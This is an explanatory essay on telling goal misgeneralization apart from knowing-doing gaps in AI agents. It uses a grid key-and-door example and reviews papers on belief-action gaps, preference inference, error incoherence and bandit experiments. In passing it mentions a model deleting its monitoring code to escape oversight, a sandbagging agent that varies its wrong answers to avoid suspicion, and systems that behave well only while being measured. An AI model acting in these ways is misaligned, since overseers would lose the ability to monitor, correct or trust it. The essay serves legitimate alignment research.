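# Goal mismatch versus knowing-doing gaps in AI agents

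## Four explanations for an agent that acts against what it knows

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions, observes their effects and uses those observations to choose its next actions. Agents sometimes act badly even when they have all the information they need to act well. AI safety researchers want to know why, because different faults can cause the same bad action. In a goal mismatch, the agent competently pursues an unintended objective, although it could have pursued the intended one. In an execution failure, the agent has the right objective and the information it needs, but its action does not follow from them.

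A goal mismatch and a knowing-doing gap can look alike, as one move in a simple grid game shows. The agent has to reach a goal cell, but a locked door blocks the route, and the agent can pass only after it has collected a key from another cell. Standing next to the door without the key, the agent tries to move through it and stays where it was.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a grid with these rules to study gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. At every step, the model received all the information it needed: a text drawing of the whole grid, with coordinates and a note of whether it was carrying the key. It wrote out some reasoning and then chose one of four moves. In three of the failures the researchers examined, the model moved towards a blocked cell, yet when asked separately about the same grid, it correctly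 answered that the way was blocked. The researchers chose these three cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such moves are. The model also answered the questions in a separate run, so it may have worked out the answer when asked without having used it when it moved.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, carries out its chosen actions and feeds back the results. The agent's policy is the rule, usually learned, for choosing an action in a given situation. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that scores how well the agent did, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. This text is useful evidence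 about a decision, but it may not reflect the computation that produced the decision.

### What each explanation predicts

There are at least four ways to explain the move into the door.

The agent may have a mistaken belief. If it believes it is carrying the key, moving into the door is sensible.

The agent may have misread the instruction. Suppose it was told to "get to the door and then the goal" and took reaching the door to be a task in itself. Its picture of the grid is correct, and it is doing what it mistakenly thinks it was asked to do.

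A goal mismatch would have begun earlier, during training. If the key lay on the way to the door in every training grid, an agent that only headed for the door would have picked up the key and earned full reward. Heading for the door would then be a proxy goal, an objective that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. In a grid where the key lies off to one side, this agent would go straight to the door, even though it has the skills to fetch the key first.

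In an execution failure, the agent has the goal cell as its objective and has registered that the door is locked and that it lacks the key, but it moves into the door anyway.

An investigator can try to separate the four by changing one thing and leaving the rest of the situation alone.

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | State plainly that the agent has no key and the door is locked | The agent goes to the key |
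| Misread instruction | Reword the request and leave the description of the grid as it was | The agent goes to the key |
| Goal mismatch | Move the door to another part of the grid | The agent finds its way to the door's new position, still without the key |
| Execution failure | Keep the facts and the request, but have the agent write down the result of each possible move before it chooses | The agent moves into the door less often |

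These tests are less clean than they appear in the table. Restating a fact can correct a false belief, but it can also fix an execution failure by drawing attention to a fact the agent had but wasn't using. Writing down the result of each move may expose a mistaken belief as well as repair the step from belief to action. A result from one change therefore narrows the possible explanations without establishing which is correct.

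Moving the door is the most informative change when testing for a goal mismatch, because an agent with a different objective should keep making errors that lead to the same outcome. But a habit can look like a goal. Okcu and colleagues found that their model favored some moves before it had written any reasoning. At that point, the move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.66 when that move was to the right, but 0.14 when it was up or down. If the door is on the right, a model with this habit will seem to be pursuing the door, so putting the door on the left would distinguish the habit from the goal.

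### Belief, preference and decision

Okcu and colleagues divide an agent into three components: its belief about the current state of the environment, its preferences among possible outcomes, and a decision mechanism that turns beliefs and preferences into an action. They use these terms operationally, to describe what they measure, and do not claim that the model has human-like thoughts or intentions.

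Three of the explanations fit this division easily. A mistaken belief is a fault in the belief component, a goal mismatch in the preferences, and an execution failure in the decision mechanism. A misread instruction is harder to place, because it is a false belief about the request rather than the grid, and it makes the agent rank outcomes wrongly. Someone who looked only at which outcomes the agent favours would probably mistake it for a goal mismatch. Unlike a goal mismatch, it should be fixable with a clearer request.

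The division also allows a precise measure of how far an action departs from the agent's own beliefs and preferences. Okcu and colleagues define the belief-action gap as the average value of the best available move minus the average value of the move the agent made. Each average covers the move's results in every state the agent considers possible, weighted by how likely the agent considers that state and valued by the agent's own preferences.

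Suppose the agent at the door is 90% sure it doesn't have the key. Pushing against a locked door is worth 0 to it, and passing through with the key is worth 3. A step towards the key is worth 1 if it still needs the key and 0 if it doesn't. On average, then, moving into the door is worth 0.3 and a step towards the key is worth 0.9. Moving into the door therefore has a belief-action gap of 0.6, which measures how far the agent has acted against its own beliefs and values.

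If the agent instead believes there is a 90% chance that it has the key, moving into the door is worth 2.7 on average and a step towards the key only 0.1. The gap is zero because the move follows from what the agent believes. The gap would also be zero if the agent knew it had no key but valued touching the door above everything else. A very bad move can therefore have a gap of zero, which shows only that the fault lies outside the decision mechanism.

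Uncertainty separately limits how well an agent can do. In the case with the gap of 0.6, an agent that knew whether it had the key could choose the right move every time and would average 1.2. An agent that is unsure can average at most 0.9. The difference of 0.3 is the value of perfect information, and no improvement in the decision mechanism would recover it.

To apply the measure to a real model, researchers have to estimate its beliefs and values, since they can't observe either directly. Okcu and colleagues estimate beliefs with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. van Duijn and colleagues give the best-known example, a small network that other researchers had trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network never received the rules or a picture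 of the board, yet probes could recover the position of the pieces from its activations. A successful probe shows that information is available inside the network, but not that the network uses it. The Othello researchers tested whether the network used the information by editing the board position encoded in the activations, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

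To estimate an agent's values, Okcu and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain the agent's choices. If an agent moves into doors regularly enough, this method may well infer a preference for doors, and a persistent execution failure would then appear as a goal mismatch.

This difficulty is general. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. Observers can be fairly sure what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are often uncertain. An agent that moves into a locked door might want to reach the goal and wrongly believe it has the key, or it might want to reach the door itself and have no false beliefs.

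### Definitions that ask what the agent could have done

An agent that could never have fetched the key is incompetent, and there is little point in asking whether it had the wrong goal. Several definitions of goal mismatch therefore include a test of capability.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set out the test for agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them for an objective that only coincided with the intended one during training. Under their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the following hold in the new setting:

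- the agent's capabilities include those necessary for the intended goal
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Here, a model is "capable" of a task if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training it from scratch. Tuning includes rewording the prompt and fine-tuning, which is further training, on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is "consistent with a goal" if the model already performs that task well without tuning. The network need not contain an internal representation of the goal or any desire to pursue it. An earlier definition required only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and fail to earn high reward. Shah and colleagues added the capability requirement to exclude agents that cannot pursue the intended goal, and they call their account of capability provisional.

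OpenAI's researchers had already used a similar idea of capability for Codex, a language model that writes code. In an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), they call a model "intent misaligned" if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and it can both output A and distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. They offer these as sufficient conditions, and acknowledge in a footnote that the definition has problems.

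Their main test placed three worked examples ahead of each programming task. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, which showed that it was capable of writing better code. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The researchers did not test directly whether Codex could tell when the user wanted correct code, but assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether the buggy examples had lowered performance only because they were unlike the training data, which would make the result a failure of robustness. They thought this unlikely to be a large factor, since the public code in the training data contains many similar bugs.

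*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misalignment as a case where an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. If the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm the developer did not intend, the paper calls this a mistake. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance. A later essay, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, uses the same distinction but refers to the user's intent instead of the developer's.

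The DeepMind definition uses "knowing" very broadly, to cover any reason for the harmful output that lies within the system or its training process. This includes a factor the model could not put into words but a probe could read from its activations. The definition excludes reasons that lie only in the outside world. For example, if an AI system jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the joke counts as a mistake.

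These definitions give different results for an agent that correctly answers that the door is locked and then moves into it. Suppose a different prompt would get it to fetch the key, and it can tell that the user wants the key fetched. It then meets the Codex conditions for intent misalignment, which do not require the unwanted output to serve another purpose. It does not meet the conditions for goal misgeneralization unless its behaviour also amounts to competent pursuit of something else, such as contact with the door. Under the DeepMind definition the answer is unclear, even if the move did some harm. A probe could perhaps detect from the activations that the door is locked, which would suggest that the agent knows it. But DeepMind also attributes mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information, and an inability to act on information is arguably a lack of capability. An execution failure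 can thus count as misalignment in one paper and not in another, so readers who see the word in an incident report need to check which definition the writer is using.

### Why the cause decides the remedy

People usually respond to an agent that performs badly by trying to make it better at its task. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain why this can backfire in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They consider an agent that plans with two learned components. A transition model predicts which state will follow from an action, and a reward model estimates how good that state is. The agent uses the first to predict where possible sequences of actions would lead and the second to evaluate the results.

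If the agent fails because its predictions are poor, a better transition model should help. In the grid, the agent would learn that it stays in place when it pushes against a locked door. If the fault is a systematic bias in the reward model, a better transition model leaves the bias in place and helps the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. An agent that scores states by how close they are to the door would use its better predictions to find a shorter route to the door. This is harmless in a grid, but an agent with wide access to real systems could do more damage after the improvement than before.

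This is a theoretical argument about a simplified agent, but some evidence points the same way. The Codex researchers looked for problems that greater capability would not fix or would make worse, and in their test the shortfall after buggy examples grew with model size. In one game that Shah and colleagues studied, an agent that skilfully followed a misleading partner ended with a heavily negative score, while random movement would usually have earned 0 or 1.

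In their 2025 DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues recommend addressing mistakes with more capable systems and ordinary safety engineering: keeping AI out of extreme-stakes situations, verifying actions before they take effect, and deploying in stages. For misalignment, they recommend better oversight during training. In case that training fails, they also recommend monitoring and access controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider.

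Choosing the wrong explanation can lead to the wrong safeguards. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that deletes the code an AI company uses to monitor it. If the model did this out of confusion, for example while trying to make the software run faster, a simple filter that holds back destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures.

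Fixing an execution failure means changing how the agent uses its information and objective to choose an action, for instance by training it on the decisions themselves or by using a harness that makes it check a move before committing to it. More information will not necessarily help, since the agent already has what it needs to know, and a clearer objective will not help if the objective is already right.

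### The phrase "knowing-doing gap"

The phrase "knowing-doing gap" was familiar in management writing well before AI researchers took it up. Pfeffer and Sutton (2000) asked in *The knowing-doing gap* why so many firms fail to do what they know they should.

An early use of the term "knowing-doing gap" for language-model agents is in *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests models on computer games. In NetHack, a dungeon game, models often left the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game at once. When asked in a separate conversation, the same models correctly said that leaving meant instant death. They also died from eating rotten food, which they could identify as dangerous, and from overeating after the prompt had advised against it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) applied the term to a model asked to calculate the best option and then act on the result.

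As a measurement, the gap is the difference between how often an agent identifies the right action and how often it takes it. van Duijn and colleagues list three candidate accounts of what lies behind it:

- the capacity to act well is lacking
- the capacity is present, but the model does not deploy it spontaneously
- the model represents the relevant information, but the representation is not connected to the selection of actions.

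Researchers also discuss these explanations for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, and so how they will behave. Models often describe a character's beliefs correctly but then fail to act, or to predict, in line with them. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. The study compared two explanations, that models lack the capacity and that they have it but don't use it. It found that a substantial part of the gap across its tests could be recovered without a new model, which favours the view that much of the capacity was already there. However, the task was to predict what a character would do, and a model that does this well might still choose its own actions badly.

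The explanation that information fails to connect to action is the hardest to test. Van Duijn and colleagues propose altering a model's internal representation of another player's beliefs midway through a cooperative game such as Hanabi, where good play depends on those beliefs but the model is never asked about them. If the model's moves changed to match, the representation would be guiding its actions. They knew of no one who had done this.

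All three accounts assume that the agent has the right objective, but a wrong objective could widen the measured gap just as an execution failure would. For example, an agent that had learned to head for doors could correctly answer that the door was locked and that it should get the key first, and then walk into the door anyway.

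## What behaviour alone can and cannot establish

An observer who had watched the door-seeking agent in every possible grid and could predict all its moves still could not tell from those moves alone whether the agent wants to reach doors, or wants to reach the goal cell and is bad at getting there. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about people, whose preferences an AI system might try to learn from their behaviour, but the proof applies to any agent.

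One model divides an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, π, so that π = p(R). The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its faults, including forgetfulness, false beliefs and a failure to look ahead. An observer sees only the policy and must infer a planner and a reward function that would produce it.

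### Three explanations of one move

The agent standing next to the locked door without the key can push the door or step towards the key, and it always pushes. At least three planner-reward pairs produce this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for pushing | Reward for stepping towards the key | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always pushes | 0 | 0 | Push |
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Push |
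| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Push |

Under the rational planner, which picks the action with the highest reward, the agent pushes the door because it wants to. Under the anti-rational planner, the agent wants to avoid pushing the door but pushes it anyway, because it always does the opposite of what it wants.

A planner that ignores reward would push whatever its reward values were. If it had a reward of 1 for stepping towards the key, the agent would have the intended objective, but that objective would have no effect on its actions. This would be an extreme execution failure. A rational planner with a reward of 1 for pushing would have a goal mismatch. Both explanations predict a push every time, so seeing more pushes doesn't help to choose between them.

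An observer can do the same for a whole policy by inventing a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The agent will then always look perfectly rational. This affects the test of moving the door to see whether the agent follows it. If it does, its behaviour fits both a rational planner that values doors and a planner that ignores reward and heads for doors. Most people would dismiss the second explanation because they don't expect a fault in planning to produce such well-directed movement. That assumption is sensible, but it isn't based on observing the agent.

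Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, changes neither the best behaviour nor the agent's order of preference, so it does no harm. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer watches a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. More environments would not help here, because the proof already allows the observer to know the complete policy. A wrong guess can also lead to a large loss. Whatever a would-be helper does, there is some reward function that observation can't rule out under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

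### Why the simplest pair may be the wrong one

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward can generate the policy by applying one to the other. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
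2. A short program can build each of the three pairs in the table from the policy. For example, the program for the rational planner needs only the policy, a rule giving 1 to whatever the policy does, and an instruction to pick the highest number.
3. All three pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible, and a preference for simplicity can't exclude them.

They then argue that the true pair is probably more complex, because it has to specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes and how bad each mistake is. For instance, irrelevant numbers sway people who are asked to price goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A true account of their preferences would have to include the size of each effect. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it is weaker than the rest because a very complicated pair can still be the shortest way to generate a complicated policy.

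A separate result does not need the conjecture. Negating both the true planner and the true reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the two changes cancel out, and it makes the description only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes an objective from its exact opposite. For example, an agent that wants to reach the goal cell and is good at it behaves the same as an agent that wants to avoid the goal cell and is so bad at avoiding it that it goes straight there.

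The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which their preferred planner-reward pair was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count running time, and a rule that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex, but they found similar ways around both.

Looking inside an agent may help show what it wants when its behaviour does not. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls, which means she matches his bet instead of folding. She may want Bob's money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have guessed from his confident play that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet either could explain her call. The algorithms also differ. One estimates her chance of winning from the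 cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. Reading the algorithm would reveal what she wants, provided its variables mean what their names suggest. A neural network's internal variables don't come with names, so researchers first have to work out what they represent.

### Assuming that mistakes are random

The other solution is to assume something about how agents go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they define what counts as a mistake. They think people who judge each other's motives must share some of these assumptions.

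The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It holds that an agent makes mistakes at random and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability that the agent takes action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value of action a under the goal the observer is considering, and the sum runs over the available actions a′. β measures how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and when β is very large it almost always takes the best action.

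This formula fixes the planner, which lets an observer compare goals. Suppose the agent wants either to reach the goal cell or to touch the door. Stepping towards the key is worth 1 and pushing the door is worth 0 if it wants to reach the goal cell, and the values are reversed if it wants to touch the door. With β = 1, an agent that wants to reach the goal cell will step towards the key 73% of the time and push the door 27% of the time. Suppose an observer sees seven steps towards the key and three pushes. This behaviour is about 55 times more likely from an agent that wants to reach the goal cell than from one that wants to touch the door, so the observer finds the right goal despite three mistakes. The formula also rules out the anti-rational planner, since β can't be negative.

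The method misleads when an agent keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the agent wants the goal cell but has a habit of moving right, and the door is on its right. It pushes the door ten times out of ten. The formula makes touching the door the more likely goal by about 22,000 to 1, because it treats the pushes as ten independent pieces of evidence when a single habit produced them all. Assuming a less reliable agent, with β = 0.1, lowers the odds to 2.7 to 1, but they still favour the door and rise with every push.

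Some of the researchers Armstrong and Mindermann cite allow for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer the bias and the preferences together. This should work better than assuming random noise, but only if the agent's actual fault is one of the biases they allow for.

### Assuming that planning is limited

Many failures are systematic rather than random. For example, an agent may follow a sensible plan that fails because the agent didn't look far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to infer goals from plans like these.

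One example tests a goal-inference method on an agent that moves through a grid of keys, locked doors and coloured gems. The agent's goal is the blue gem, and to reach it the agent needs to collect two keys at the bottom of the grid. Instead, it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, and then gets stuck. The method still infers that the blue gem was the goal, because the agent passed the door to the red gem without opening it and unlocked the first door on the way to the blue one.

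An observer who assumed noisy rationality would find this hard to explain. Using up the key puts the blue gem out of reach for good, so for an agent that wants the blue gem it is one of the most costly mistakes available, and the formula makes it very unlikely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make it likely by modelling how the agent plans:

1. The agent has one goal from a list of possible goals.
2. It searches for a plan but can examine only a limited number of future states. The limit varies at random.
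3. If it reaches the limit before finding a complete plan, it settles for a partial plan that leads somewhere promising.
4. It follows the plan until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, and then searches again.

The search is also partly random. The agent examines a possible next state s with probability proportional to exp(−f(s, g)/γ), where f(s, g) is the cost of reaching s plus the estimated distance from s to the goal g, and γ sets the amount of randomness. This resembles the formula for noisy rationality, but the randomness affects which plans the agent considers, and once the agent has a plan, it follows it exactly.

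The method infers the agent's goal by keeping many guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the method extends the plans and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the moves correctly. In the researchers' experiments, it was more accurate than a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning and often used far less computation.

The method assumes that the agent's real goal is on the list and that the agent does what it has planned. The second assumption seriously limits the method's use for studying knowing-doing gaps, because the model cannot represent an agent that finds the right plan and then does something else. Anyone applying the method to such an agent would have to conclude that the agent hadn't searched far enough or, if the behaviour persisted, that it had a different goal.

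Moving the door, or adding a second one that leads away from the goal cell, can still help distinguish poor planning from a different goal. But inferring a different goal requires assuming that poor planning would not happen to lead the agent to every door.

### Measuring whether mistakes are consistent

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model makes the same mistake each time it attempts a task, which is simpler than determining its goal. The idea is that a model pursuing the wrong goal should keep producing the same wrong result, while one that can't pursue any goal reliably should produce results that vary between attempts.

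They use a standard statistical formula:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Statisticians usually measure both by training a model several times, but Hägele and colleagues ran the same trained model repeatedly on each question. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if all the error comes from bias and 1 if it all comes from variance. For a set of questions, they add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors.

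For example, each answer to a multiple-choice question with four options can be written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer, so a right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong answer an error of 2. The table gives the averages for four imaginary models that each answer the question 12 times. The correct answer is A.

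| Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D four times each | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A, B, C and D three times each | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A nine times, B three times | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The model that answers B every time has an error-incoherence of 0. The model in the last row also makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, yet it has the highest error-incoherence of the four, because its wrong answers differ from its right ones. A model that pursued one particular wrong goal in a quarter of its attempts would get the same score. High error-incoherence therefore doesn't show that a model's failures differ from each other.

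Hägele and colleagues based most of their multiple-choice results on a version of the formula that compares probabilities differently. They found the same general pattern with the squared-error version used here.

### What the study found

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3. These were advanced reasoning models at the time of the work, in summer 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions from the benchmark GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and 500 software problems from SWE-bench, where unit tests check whether the model's code works. The models also answered questions on safety topics, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

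The clearest result is that, on all these tasks, error-incoherence was higher for questions on which models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models also reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and the attempts at each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts, although accuracy was about the same.

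Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think larger budgets may give models more chance to notice and correct their mistakes. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally long and short attempts.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, up to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer mistakes on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

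Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell much faster. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. In this experiment, unlike the others, the variance came from the 4,096 starting points and not from repeated attempts at the same problem, because each network always chose its most probable output.

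When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers on GPQA in groups of up to 32, the variance was inversely proportional to the group size and the bias did not change. For the model in the last row of the table, averaging groups of four would cut the variance from 0.375 to about 0.094 and the error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.43. An agent that acts in the real world often can't average its attempts, since it can't undo one to make another.

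Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Bias can arise because the model departs from its training objective, or because the training objective departs from what the developers intended. They believe their tasks involved little of the second kind. Where a training objective is badly specified, however, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable, which they think makes research on such objectives relatively more important.

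### From consistent mistakes to wrong goals

Consistent mistakes are weak evidence of a wrong goal, because other faults also appear as consistent bias. An agent with a habit of moving right will fail in the same way every time the door is on its right. A language model that correctly calculates which option to try, but always takes the one that has given the best results so far, will also make consistent mistakes, as will an agent with a fixed false belief.

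In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM (2026) made a related objection to the experiment with small networks. He argued that the smaller networks had a large bias because they could not follow the algorithm to the end, and that nothing suggests they had a different objective. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that a lack of ability could itself make a network tend to behave in a certain way. That is true, but it does not answer the objection for anyone who wants to know what caused the bias.

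The scoring can also hide variation. On SWE-bench, the researchers recorded whether the model's code passed each unit test. If a model fails a test in all 30 attempts, that counts as a perfectly consistent error, even if it wrote a different bug each time.

Scattered mistakes can come from a single stable goal. Suppose an agent wants to get through any unlocked door but doesn't know which of three doors is unlocked. It may sensibly try a different one on each attempt. One commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose moves at random, so an expert player would look incoherent by this measure. An agent that was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability, might also vary its wrong answers to avoid suspicion.

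Another commenter on the same post defended the link between wrong goals and consistent mistakes, arguing that a capable agent with the wrong goal will generally know the best way to achieve it and has no reason to act differently unless the alternative is at least as good. A confused agent has no such reason to be consistent, so high variance should make a capable agent with a wrong goal somewhat less likely. This argument is fair when there is one best way to reach the wrong goal and the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable. Even this commenter thought the study was only extremely weak evidence about whether much more capable AI would be confused or scheming.

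RobertM also complained that the paper ignores AI systems that deliberately hide their goals. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, saying that such a system would consistently achieve an outcome its developers didn't want, which would show up as bias. But it would show up only if the system pursued that outcome during the tests. If the system behaved well whenever researchers were measuring it, there would be no errors to divide into bias and variance.

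The critics and the research team also disagreed about how incoherence changes with model size. RobertM thought the paper emphasised the settings where larger models were more incoherent, when in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the three main comparisons showed a clear rise in incoherence. One of those two was a small survey in which some people ranked AI models, animals, humans and institutions by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. It measures people's opinions, so it adds little to the evidence from the models' own errors. Sohl-Dickstein also gave a safer conclusion, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent.

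The team accepted some of the criticism. One member said in an early reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that the study measured only whether a model's errors are consistent across repeated attempts. Sohl-Dickstein apologised that the team had written the accompanying blog post in haste, and revised it, but defended the paper.

The finding about reasoning length has held up better, although its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make a plausible case for more of the available answers than a short one can. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

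In the squared-error version, a model that gets a question wrong more often, with the same mix of wrong answers, has a lower error-incoherence. This contradicts another commenter, who called the result trivial, arguing that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that mistakes are a form of variance. The rise in error-incoherence with reasoning length therefore needs some other explanation.

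*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that a single measure of incoherence mixes together problems that need different remedies. A model may lose track of important information over a long task, it may fail to look for information it needs, or its values may be wrong for the situation. The essay proposes a test for each:

- Repeat the important information just before the model acts. If the model now acts well, it had lost track of the information.
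- Give the model a chance to ask for more information. If it asks and then avoids the mistake, it had failed to look.
- Attribute the failures that remain to the model's values.

The essay predicts that lost information will explain most of the incoherence in long tasks, but it offers no data. Its last step also overlooks the case of a model that has the information in view and still doesn't act on it. That model would fail both tests, and the essay would wrongly count this execution failure as a fault in the model's values.

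## Bandit experiments: correct calculations, greedy choices

To measure a knowing-doing gap, researchers need a task in which they can work out the right action at every step and check whether the agent has worked it out too. The multi-armed bandit is one of the simplest such tasks. An agent faces several buttons, usually called arms after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each button gives random rewards around a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. The agent has to collect as much reward as it can in a limited number of presses.

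Exploitation means pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far, and exploration means trying others to learn what they give. Exploring may reduce reward now, but finding a better button increases the reward on every later press. Exploration is therefore most valuable when many presses remain, and has no value on the last one. *DORA Explorer* (2026) describes the bandit as a minimal "unit test" for exploration, since the agent's choices never change the situation it faces.

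Researchers usually score an agent by its regret, the reward it lost by not pressing the best button every time:

Regret = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

Here μ* is the average reward of the best button, μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the button pressed at step t, and the sum runs over all the presses.

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, is a standard way to balance exploring and exploiting. It gives each button a a value and chooses the highest:

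UCB(a) = average reward from a so far + √(2 ln t / n(a))

In this formula, t is the total number of presses so far and n(a) is the number of times the agent has pressed button a. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the agent presses the button more. A button with no presses has an infinite value, so an agent that follows UCB tries every button once before it repeats any.

### Measuring knowing and doing

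In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues used bandits to measure the knowing-doing gap. BALROG had already reported such a gap in computer games, but those games were too complex for precise measurement. The researchers gave Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, 64 bandit problems with 50 presses each. At every step, they showed the model its past presses and rewards and told it to write down the UCB rule, calculate the value of every button and act on the result. It could use up to 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

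To score knowing, the researchers recalculated the UCB values themselves. They counted the model's reasoning as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button. They didn't require exact numbers, because the model struggled with logarithms and square roots. To score doing, they sorted each action into one of these categories:

- **optimal**, if the button had the highest UCB value of all
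- **greedy**, if it was not optimal but had the highest UCB value among the buttons already tried
- **other**, if it was neither.

The table gives the results as percentages of all the model's actions.

| Reasoning | Greedy | Optimal | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Incorrect | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The paper reports these results inconsistently, even in the latest version, published at ICLR 2026. According to the main text, the model chose greedily 58% of the time and optimally 21% of the time after correct reasoning, but the introduction gives 64% for greedy actions. The 58% is a share of all actions. Dividing 58.1 by 90.3, the total for correct reasoning in the top row of the table, gives the share after correct reasoning, which is 64%. The same calculation gives 24% for optimal actions. The paper also gives the rate of correct reasoning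 as 87% in the main text and 89% in an appendix, rather than the table's 90%.

None of this changes the main finding. The model identified the UCB choice about 90% of the time but made that choice only about 22% of the time, a gap of at least 65 percentage points.

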